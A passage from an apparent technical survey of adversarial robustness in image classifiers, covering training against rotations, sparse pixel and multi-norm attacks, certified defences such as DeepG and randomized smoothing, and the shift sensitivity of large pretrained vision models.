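| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 97.32% | 99.40% | 96.95% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 80.37% | 7.85% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.02% | 58.90% | 92.70% | 69.65% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 93.38% | 77.33% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 31.42% | 73.19% | 40.21% |
| ImageNet, random | 65.96% | 32.90% | 72.44% | 44.46% |
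| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 52.76% | 74.92% | 56.45% |

Random augmentation is nearly enough to make models robust on MNIST, and it provides most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. It helps little on ImageNet, where it raises accuracy under the grid search by 1.5 points and lowers accuracy on clean photographs by ten. Worst-of-10 training raises ImageNet accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

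Random augmentation lowers the average loss over all settings, which a few bad angles hardly affect. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way labels 90.92% of pictures correctly at one random setting but only 58.90% when the attacker picks the worst one. Suppose that 2% of the settings fool the network on some picture. A single random draw finds one of them 2% of the time, while ten draws include at least one 18% of the time. The training step then uses that setting if its loss is the highest of the ten.

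On ImageNet, the network trained with random augmentation is more accurate on randomly turned photographs (68.60%) than on upright ones (65.96%), probably because its training included hardly any upright ones. This may explain why random augmentation lowers clean accuracy. Voting, which turns every photograph a little before classifying it, recovers most of the lost accuracy.

The ImageNet gain from worst-of-10 training comes almost entirely from rotations. Under rotations alone, accuracy rises from 44.98% to 61.06%, but under translations alone it rises only from 60.42% to 61.18%. Standard ImageNet training already crops photographs at random, so the standard network had seen many off-centre objects.

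Voting helps most when the network has trained on rotations. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, it raises accuracy under the grid search by five points but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by twelve. The best CIFAR-10 result, 81.52%, came from combining voting with worst-of-10 training over a wider range of 40 degrees and 4 pixels. The wider range is useful because the vote can add 15 degrees to the attacker's 30, so the network has to classify pictures turned by up to 45 degrees.

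These gains partly depend on what fills the empty corners of a turned picture. Engstrom and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with random augmentation and either black corners or corners filled by mirroring the picture's edge, then ran the grid search with each fill:

| Fill in training | Grid, black fill | Grid, mirrored fill |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirrored | 41.46% | 53.95% |
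| Alternating at random | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Changing the fill lowers the score by 12 to 19 points, even though the angles and shifts are the same in both tests. The tolerance of rotation that a network learns from rotated pictures with black corners therefore depends partly on the fill. Alternating between the two fills in training nearly closes the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how well the network would perform with a third.

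### Training on sparse attacks

Croce and Hein replaced ordinary PGD with their sparse attack, PGD₀, in the training loop. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.0% accuracy when CornerSearch could change ten pixels, more than four times the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained network. Its clean accuracy was 82.31%, six points below the undefended network's. On MNIST, sparse training raised accuracy from 9.2% to 39.8% when CornerSearch could change 15 pixels, and lowered clean accuracy from 99.17% to 96.38%.

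Sparse training lost some of the robustness that ℓ∞ training provides. The sparse-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 34.6% against the attack that makes small, hard-to-see changes to 100 pixels in areas of uneven colour, about 16 points below the ℓ∞-trained network.

The 46% was probably too optimistic as well. *Sparse-PGD* reports tests of two networks trained with PGD₀, using Croce and Hein's training settings but allowing 20 changed pixels. The networks scored 56.0% and 61.1% under PGD₀, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under a combination of stronger attacks, because they had mostly learned to resist the pixels that a weak attack picks. CornerSearch alone left them with 16.5% and 24.1%, so the larger number of pixels accounts for only part of the drop.

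The training attack in *Sparse-PGD* picks its pixels more effectively. It stores a new colour and a separate score for every pixel, and applies the new colours only at the k pixels with the highest scores. Each step moves the colours by the sign of the gradient, as in ordinary PGD, and moves the scores along the gradient. In one variant, the colours of unselected pixels also change, so a pixel selected later already has a useful colour. If the selection stays the same for several steps without fooling the network, the attack draws new random scores.

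During training, the attack runs for 20 steps per batch and may change more pixels than the attacker can at test time. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) give the training limit on CIFAR-10 as 120 pixels, six times the test limit. The following table gives CIFAR-10 results at the test limit of 20 pixels. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if every attack in a fixed suite fails on it.

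| Training | Clean | Best gradient attack | Sparse-RS | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, with diffusion-model images | 92.4% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| ℓ1 | 80.7% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| PGD₀, with TRADES | 90.0% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Training on the stronger attack with the TRADES loss raises accuracy under attack from almost zero to 61.7% and lowers accuracy on clean images by four percentage points. This substantially reduces the few-pixel weakness, at least for 20 pixels.

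The network in the second row was trained on synthetic images, like the leading network on RobustBench, but it still failed on 94% of pictures when the attacker could change 20 pixels. The other three ℓ∞-trained networks in the comparison classified between 5.3% and 6.7% correctly. None of these four networks is the current leader, but their results give no sign that more data and higher ℓ∞ robustness also improve robustness to sparse attacks.

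The network trained on Sparse-PGD without TRADES scores 75.3% under gradient attacks but 36.2% under random search. Such a gap is a common sign of gradient masking, so a better attack might still lower the 61.7%. Training on the random search instead doesn't work, because the search is weak when it can run for only 20 iterations.

On larger photographs, retraining did not reduce clean accuracy. A network trained with Sparse-PGD on 100 ImageNet classes had 86.2% clean accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the undefended network, and kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacker could change 200 pixels. These figures come from 500 photographs. The attacker could also change a smaller share of each image than on CIFAR-10, since 200 pixels are 0.4% of one of these photographs, whereas 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture.

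### Why one-step sparse training collapses

Training on CIFAR-10 with twenty attack steps per batch took more than five hours on one GPU. Cutting the attack to a single step reduced robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0%. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists the one-step attack very well but has no resistance to stronger attacks.

When one-step ℓ∞ training fails, the usual cause is that the changes have the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also explains the sparse case by shrinking the one-step changes. Accuracy fell from 77.5% on clean pictures to 69.1% at a fifth of the full change, then rose to 90.4% at full size. The full attack suite cut accuracy to 0.0%, which no size of one-step change came close to, and it changed quite different pixels from the one-step attack. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a single step picks the wrong pixels,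 which adjusting the size of the change can't fix.

They also found that the training loss is unusually uneven for sparse attacks. After a small update to the weights, the most damaging pixels may be completely different ones, so the gradient that guides training can jump. They measured a less smooth loss than in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training even when the attacker could change just one pixel.

Their remedy has three parts. Soft labels replace "certainly a cat" with a set of probabilities, based partly on the network's own earlier predictions. A mixed loss counts clean pictures as well as attacked ones. Random noise on the training pictures changes more pixels than the attack alone would. The soft labels matter most, since adding them to plain one-step training gave 29.3% robust accuracy, while adding only the mixed loss gave 2.6%.

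Together, the three parts gave 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training. Twenty-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes. Clean accuracy was about 82% in both cases, while the earlier network had 89.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% robust accuracy. The method saves a lot of training time, but compared with the earlier network it adds only 1.3 points of robust accuracy and loses about 8 points of clean accuracy.

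### Union training by maximum and by average

Training on rotations doesn't protect a network against noise: the CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of 4/255. They therefore trained networks against several kinds of perturbation at once, which is called union training. For each picture they ran every attack Aₖ and then used one of two losses:

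$$L_{\text{max}} = \max_{k} L(\theta, A_k(x), y), \qquad L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_k(x), y)$$

The "max" version trains only on the attack that causes the highest loss on that picture, and the "average" version trains on all n attacks. If noise gives a loss of 0.4 and rotation a loss of 2.0, the "max" version trains on the rotated picture alone, while the "average" version trains on both, with a mean loss of 1.2. In both versions, the time spent on attacks grows with the number of attacks.

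Comparing a union-trained network with specialists, each trained and tested on a single attack, shows how much accuracy union training loses. If it lost none, the network would match each specialist on that specialist's attack. Its accuracy when the attacker can choose either attack could then be as high as the weaker specialist's, provided the two attacks succeeded on the same pictures. The table compares these ideal accuracies with those of networks trained by the "max" method.

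| Data and attacks | Average over attacks: specialists | Average: union | Attacker chooses: ideal | Attacker chooses: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and spatial | 93.0% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 76.8% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 68.6% | 64.1% | 66.2% | 61.1% |

Union training lowers accuracy by about four to five points on average, and by five to eight when the attacker chooses which attack to use. That loss is worth accepting to avoid having no protection against one of the attacks. The trade-off theorem for ℓ∞ noise and rotations allowed a much worse outcome on its artificial data, so real images evidently contain features that survive both.

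The loss in accuracy isn't always even across attacks. On MNIST, the union-trained network scored 89.6% under ℓ∞ noise, less than two points below the network trained only on that noise. Under rotations and shifts, it scored 85.6%, compared with 94.6% for the network trained only on those.

The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures under attack, so they had enough capacity to resist both attacks. They failed on new pictures, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest this may be because the networks memorised examples instead of learning features that work against both. More training data might therefore help, as it has for ℓ∞ robustness alone.

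### MNIST with three norms

On MNIST, separate networks did well against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, but a single network trained on all three kept only about 50% accuracy.

Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this failure to gradient masking. Like the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the union-trained networks use threshold filters, which make the gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training less effective. The training loss falls even though large changes to a few pixels would still fool the network. An ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss under these attacks than the networks trained on them, although it was far less robust, so training that only minimizes this loss will favor the masked network.

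Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, changed the attack itself. Running the attacks separately and comparing the results at the end means that each attack explores only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), chooses among the norms at every step:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_p\left(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\right), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L(\theta, x + \delta_p^{(t+1)}, y)$$

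Here δ is the change to the picture so far, vₚ is the step of a given size in norm p that raises the loss fastest, and Πₚ projects the result into the ball for that norm. An ℓ∞ step moves every coordinate by the same amount, an ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and an ℓ1 step in its basic form changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient.

Take a picture with two coordinates, a change so far of (0.4, 0) and a gradient of (4, 3). Let every step have size 0.1, and let the bounds be 0.4 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.6 in ℓ1. If the loss is linear nearby, the three candidates are:

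| Norm | After the step | After projection | Rise in loss from the clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 1.9 |
| ℓ2 | (0.48, 0.06) | (0.48, 0.06) | 2.1 |
| ℓ1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2.0 |

MSD keeps the ℓ2 candidate. If the gradient stays the same, MSD next picks the ℓ1 candidate, (0.56, 0.04), which lies outside the ℓ2 ball. A single search can therefore move from one ball to another. But MSD chooses greedily, so this search never reaches (0.4, 0.4), which is inside the ℓ∞ ball and would raise the loss by 2.8. A separate ℓ∞ attack would find it.

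In practice, networks trained with MSD were more robust. On MNIST, with bounds of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, the MSD network had 58.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the three norms, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, with bounds of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, MSD reached 47.0% and the best earlier method 40.6%. Maini and colleagues found that the "max" and "average" methods often produced networks that resisted attacks in one norm well and in another badly, and that the results varied between datasets. MSD improves on this, but its MNIST network still misclassifies about four digits in ten under attack, even though networks trained against a single norm can resist that norm well on MNIST.

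### A generative model for each digit

Schott and colleagues tried to build an MNIST classifier that resists ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes without adversarial training. It has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. They hoped that a few white dots or faint noise wouldn't make a 3 look like something the model for 8 would produce.

The classifier has two versions. According to Maini and colleagues, both resist ℓ0 attacks, but one resists ℓ2 and not ℓ∞ attacks, while the other resists ℓ∞ and not ℓ2 attacks. Their ℓ0 robustness is weaker than the first tests suggested, since Sparse-RS later cut the accuracy of both versions to below 50% by changing 12 pixels. Both still do far better than the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network.

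### Twenty-one attacks, one at a time

Running every attack on every image soon requires too much computation. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes stochastic adversarial training, which uses one randomly chosen attack per update. The reasoning is that training has to cover all the attacks over time, but not in every update.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, replace the random choice with a multi-armed bandit method. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and has to balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. Here each attack is a machine, and the reward for picking it is the improvement in robustness.

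The reward Rᵥ for attack v has two parts. One measures how quickly the loss under v has been falling in recent updates that used v. The other gives v a share of any change in the losses under other attacks, in proportion to how often the training used v in the meantime, so an attack that damages robustness elsewhere gets a lower reward. The selection score is

$$\tilde{R}_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

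where Nᵥ is the number of times the training has used attack v and α, set to 10, controls how much the rewards matter. The chance of picking an attack is proportional to its score times a weight that the user assigns. After 1,000 updates, an attack with a reward of 0.05 and 100 uses has a score of 1.65 + 0.37, or 2.02. One with a reward of −0.05 and only 20 uses has a score of 0.61 + 0.83, or 1.44. The second attack looks harmful so far, but its low count keeps it in the running.

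Wang and colleagues took a small CIFAR-10 network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 21 attacks. Three were norm-bounded (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1), and the other 18 included elastic deformation, fog, JPEG artefacts and an attack limited by a measure of perceptual distance.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Three norms, average | Other 18, average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90% | 31.13% | 35.88% | – |
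| One random attack per update | 84.62% | 53.81% | 49.00% | 40 min |
| All attacks, averaged | 84.56% | 53.47% | 49.46% | 13 h |
| All attacks, conflicting gradients adjusted | 84.44% | 53.78% | 50.36% | 13 h |
| Bandit | 85.26% | 52.91% | 50.67% | 40 min |

All four methods make the network much more robust on average and slightly more accurate on clean pictures. The bandit method and random choice each take about a twentieth of the time needed to run all the attacks. Averaged over both groups of attacks, the bandit scores 51.79% and random choice 51.41%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the time saved therefore comes from using one attack at a time, and using the bandit to choose it adds little.

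These figures are averages over attacks, so they are a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can choose which attack to use. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of the 18 other attacks so that most left the starting network with between 20% and 60% accuracy, which excludes the strong settings where protection tends to disappear. None of the 21 attacks uses the grid of rotations and shifts or limits the number of changed pixels.

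### Does the limit disappear or move?

Most of this evidence suggests that retraining widens the set of attacks a network resists but still leaves a limit. The clearest sign is that protection depends closely on the details of the training attack. Networks trained on rotations with black corners did much worse on rotations with mirrored corners, and networks trained on PGD₀ failed when a stronger attack chose the pixels. A combination of attacks can also fall outside the set, which is how partial rotations with weaker noise added fooled Tramèr and Boneh's union-trained networks.

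Adding more attacks to training has diminishing returns and some side effects. Wang and colleagues added their 18 other attacks in six groups. As they added more, average robustness across all attacks kept rising, but robustness to norm-bounded noise fell slightly. Robustness to two groups improved clearly once training included them, but adding a group with edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered robustness to two of the other groups.

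Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ℓ∞-trained network on one attack at a time. Training on norm-bounded noise improved accuracy under most of the other attacks, but training on most of those attacks reduced accuracy under norm-bounded noise. It therefore makes more sense to start with a network trained on norm-bounded noise and widen the set of attacks, as they did, than to train on the unusual attacks alone.

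A defender who can't list the attacks in advance needs a method that doesn't require training against each one. One attempt is the noise penalty of Dai and colleagues, described earlier with the spatial attacks. It made an ℓ∞-trained network much more resistant to smooth pixel displacement without any spatial attack in training, so protection can extend well beyond the attacks used in training. But it reduced accuracy by more than union training did to protect against attacks known in advance.

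## Certificates and the changes they cover

Robust accuracy measured after retraining may fall under a stronger attack, as it did for the networks trained on PGD₀ to resist sparse changes. A certificate removes this doubt for one model and one picture at a time, because it proves that the model's prediction stays the same for every change in a stated set.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under every allowed change. It is a lower limit on the model's robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) reports both for an MNIST network under shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. Of the digits the network labelled correctly, 1% were mislabelled when 100 random shifts of each were tried, and 77% were proved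 safe. The true share of safe digits is therefore between 77% and 99%. For the 22% that were neither mislabelled nor proved safe, either the proof method was too coarse or the random search missed a damaging shift.

### What a norm certificate covers

A certificate for an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball covers only the pictures inside the ball. The white dot and the shifted stroke from the first section lie outside the usual ℓ∞ ball, and the stroke also lies outside any ℓ2 ball of practical size.

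Networks with good ℓ∞ certificates can do badly on changes such as shifts. Balunović and colleagues trained an MNIST network with DiffAI, a method that builds ℓ∞ certification into training. Random shifts of up to 2 pixels made it fail on 51.0% of digits, compared with 52.0% for a standard network. A network trained on randomly shifted digits, with no ℓ∞ defence, failed on 4.0%.

The proof guarantees that the network's label stays the same throughout the ball, but the correct label can change within it. Tramèr and colleagues could therefore make a certified network err by altering digits by hand in ways that changed the correct label.

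### Bounding every pixel over a range of angles

Even a range of one degree contains infinitely many angles, so nobody can certify a network against rotation by trying them all. DeepG, the system that Balunović and colleagues built, encloses all the rotated pictures in a region that a network verifier can handle. It splits the range into short intervals. For each pixel in each interval, it finds two straight lines that enclose the pixel's value p at every angle φ:

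$$w_l\,\varphi + b_l \;\leq\; p(\varphi) \;\leq\; w_u\,\varphi + b_u$$

The lower line takes three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at some sampled angles and fit a line as closely as possible below them.
2. Bound how far the value could dip below this line between the samples, using a limit on how fast it can change with the angle.
3. Lower the line by that amount, so that it holds at every angle in the interval.

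In their example, a pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The fitted line is 1.07 − 0.90φ. At an angle of zero, the line is at 1.07, higher than any pixel's value, so it isn't yet a valid lower bound. The second step makes it valid by lowering it by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. The upper line works the same way.

The verifier then carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

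The lines tie all the pixels to the same angle, whereas an older method stores only each pixel's minimum and maximum over the interval. The older method's region therefore includes impossible pictures, in which one pixel has its value from one end of the interval and its neighbour has its value from the other end. With that method, the verifier certified no digits against the 2-pixel shifts.

ℓ∞ training does help with these proofs when the network also trains on shifted digits. Training on shifted digits alone allowed DeepG to certify 46.5% of digits against the shifts, and adding PGD training raised this to 77.0%. The gap between a pixel's two lines acts like noise on that pixel, so a network that resists noise is easier to certify.

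### Faster proofs and tighter intervals

DeepG is slow, and later work has mostly tried to make such proofs faster or more precise. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier fast enough to run during training, so the network learns to be easy to certify. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single straight-line bounds with piecewise linear ones, which follow each pixel's value more closely but take longer to check.

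*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest system, Super-DeepG. It replaces DeepG's iterative searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG takes 0.40 seconds per digit, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. Part of this 526-fold speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

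Speed matters because shorter intervals give tighter bounds but take more computation to cover the same range. On the same MNIST network, both systems certify 86% of digits with 6-degree intervals and 98% with 1-degree intervals. The table gives results as shares of all test pictures. For DeepG, these are its published rates multiplied by clean accuracy. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

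| System | Pictures and change | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, 2019 | MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepG, 2019 | MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels | 99.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepG, 2019 | CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| Super-DeepG | MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% |
| Super-DeepG | MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% |
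| Super-DeepG, network from Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Super-DeepG, network from Yang and colleagues | TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 26.0% | 13.0% |

On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified rotations for every digit that the network had labelled correctly, though the test used only 100 digits. Progress on photographs has been much slower. The CIFAR-10 results cover a third of the 30-degree range that Engstrom and colleagues attacked, and the networks' clean accuracy is far below the 94% or more that the best ℓ∞-trained networks reach.

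### Smoothing over shifts

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended certification to full-size ImageNet photographs by certifying the result of a vote instead of a single prediction. In this method, randomised smoothing, the network labels many randomly altered copies of a picture, and the most common label becomes the prediction. For translations, *TSS* shifts each copy by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

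If an attacker moves the picture 10 pixels to the right, the random shifts are centred on 10 instead of 0. The old and new distributions overlap heavily when σ is large, so the vote can't change much. The winning label is safe against every shift shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where p_A is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 30 pixels and shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 70 pixels.

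On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of photographs against shifts of up to 100 pixels with σ at 30. Clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. With σ at 20, they certified none because they sampled too few random copies of each photograph. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on that label's share is only about 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 76 pixels.

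### The interpolation error in rotations

This argument requires two shifts in a row to equal one longer shift, which holds for whole-pixel shifts if a mirror image fills the exposed edge. Whole-pixel shifts are also easy to certify by trying them all, since a limit of 3 pixels allows only 49. Fractional shifts, which DeepG also covers, need interpolation.

Comparing a vote over random rotations of the original picture with one over rotations of the attacked picture requires two rotations in a row to equal a single rotation, and they don't exactly. Turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once, because the second turn averages pixel values that the first turn had already averaged. This difference is called interpolation error. Because of it, the vote on the attacked picture includes pictures that never appear in the vote on the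 original, so the comparison fails.

Li and colleagues get around this with an ℓ2 certificate. They rotate the picture to many sampled angles αᵢ and, at each one, take a vote over copies with random noise on every pixel. The formula for R then gives an ℓ2 radius, with σ as the standard deviation of the noise. If S is the range of angles and x_α the picture turned by α, the label is safe throughout S when

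$$\max_{\alpha \in S}\; \min_i\; \|x_\alpha - x_{\alpha_i}\|_2 \;<\; R$$

where R is the smallest radius at any sampled angle and the original label wins every vote. In other words, the ℓ2 balls around the sampled pictures have to cover all the rotated pictures in between. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. To prove that no angle falls in a gap, the program checks a finer set of angles and adds a margin for how fast the picture can change between them. An ℓ2 certificate that doesn't cover a rotation by itself can thus help to build one that does.

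Li and colleagues also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. Their certificates therefore don't depend on what fills the corners, unlike Engstrom and colleagues' retraining results.

The noise makes rotation certificates expensive in clean accuracy. These are their ImageNet results for rotations of up to 30 degrees:

| Noise σ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
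| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

Under rotation attacks, the middle model scored 37.8%, compared with 37.0% for an undefended network. On ImageNet, the method therefore provides a guarantee but adds hardly any measured robustness. It helps much more on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed model scored about 69% under attacks of up to 30 degrees, compared with 21% for an undefended network. The smoothed model's certified accuracy was 63.6%. Because the vote shares are estimates, each certificate has a chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%.

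### Voting with most pixels missing

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, certify networks against changes to a few pixels. Their network labels thousands of copies of a picture, each keeping only a few randomly chosen pixels, and the most common label becomes the prediction. To distinguish missing pixels from black ones, the network receives two numbers for each greyscale pixel, which are v and 1 − v for a kept pixel of value v and two zeros for a missing pixel.

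Suppose an attacker changes k pixels. A copy that keeps none of them is identical to the copy the original picture would have produced, so it gets the same label. Only copies that keep at least one changed pixel can vote differently. If each copy keeps s of the d pixels, the probability of this is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{s} \bigg/ \binom{d}{s}$$

The first binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose s pixels that avoid all the changed ones, and the second counts the ways to choose any s pixels. When 45 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels are kept and one pixel is changed, the ratio is 739/784, so Δ is 45/784, or about 5.7%. Recolouring one pixel can shift at most 5.7% of the vote, whatever the new colour, so a label with more than 55.7% is safe.

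With eight changed pixels, Δ is 37.8%, and the label needs more than 87.8% of the vote. With eleven, it needs about 98%. With twelve, Δ exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the copies harder to label. Levine and Feizi got the largest median certificates on each dataset with these settings:

| Data | Pixels kept | Clean | Certified for at least half of pictures |
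|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 changed pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 changed pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 changed pixels |

The last column gives a number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Undefended networks had 93.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, so the method lowers it by about 15 points on both. The method also runs the network thousands of times for every prediction.

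On MNIST, the Pointwise attack needed a median of 31 pixels to fool the voting model and 4 to fool the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A better attack might well lower the 31, but apart from sampling error, the certificate rules out a median of 8 or less. The voting model is therefore more robust to sparse changes than the ℓ∞-trained network, whatever attacks appear later. The certificate doesn't cover small shifts, since even a one-pixel shift can change far more than eight pixels.

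### Several norms and combined changes

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) trains networks for certificates in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together and measures the share of inputs for which all three hold. Its best methods raised this share by 20% on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10 over simpler multi-norm training. They also improved geometric certificates compared with training on a single norm. This fits the DeepG results, where resistance to noise made shifts easier to certify, but geometric certificates still need their own proofs.

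Li and colleagues also certified some combined changes. On ImageNet, 26.6% of photographs kept their correct label under any rotation of up to 30 degrees together with a 20% change in brightness and added noise of ℓ2 length up to 0.05, only about four percentage points below the result for rotation alone. On CIFAR-10, they certified 55.2% of images against the same combination, while attacks reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.4%.

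When Li and colleagues widened the rotation on ImageNet from 30 to 45 degrees, with the same change in brightness but no added noise, certified accuracy fell only from 26.8% to 21.8%. But the combined certificate allows very little noise. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is a change of ℓ2 length 1.73, about 35 times the limit, so an attacker can get outside the certified set by rotating a photograph slightly and recolouring a single pixel.

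## Evidence from large pretrained models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from at most about a million labelled images. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions or even billions of images, which show objects in nearly every position, so they might tolerate shifts and rotations without special training. Some do tolerate shifts better than older networks, but shifting an image slightly still changes their answers fairly often.

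Most of these tests used models without adversarial training, so they show the effect of scale alone, not where norm-bounded training stops protecting. Only the tests of adversarially fine-tuned encoders, described below, measure that limit directly.

### One-pixel shifts

Sensitivity to tiny shifts is an old finding. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that one fixed, imperceptible change fooled the networks of the time on 30% of pictures. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer models with a more realistic shift. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, gave the network a 224 by 224 window of it, and moved the window. One edge of the scene leaves the picture and a new strip enters on the other side, as when a camera turns slightly. This method leaves no black corners to fill and keeps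 the labelled object fully in view.

The table gives their results on ImageNet photographs, with the attacker choosing the most damaging shift of the stated size. Open-CLIP is a public version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. AFC is a convolutional network designed so that shifts that wrap around the frame don't change its predictions.

| Model | Accuracy | Label changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour changes, 1 pixel |
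|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| Open-CLIP | 69.3% | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

The paper's best-known figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of pictures, comes from the last column. For each photograph, Shifman and Weiss searched 1,300 others of the same class for the one with the most similar features, and checked whether the shift changed the match. The shift changes the label much less often than the match. Several photographs of the same class may be almost equally similar to the original, so a small difference in the features could change which one ranks first.

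Large-scale pretraining doesn't consistently make labels more stable. DINOv2 changes its label about half as often as ResNet-50 but slightly more often than ConvNeXt-L, and open-CLIP does worse than ResNet-50 despite training on two billion captioned images. The comparison with open-CLIP isn't quite fair, because Shifman and Weiss measured its accuracy by comparing features with those of labelled examples, while the other models in the table used a trained linear classifier. AFC has the most stable labels but is less accurate than ResNet-50.

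None of these models had adversarial training. Shifman and Weiss found a way to make them more stable without retraining. Their program scores every possible crop of the image by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives exactly the same pixels. With DINOv2, this reduced the share of images whose predicted label changed after a one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

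### Vision-language models under shifts and rotations

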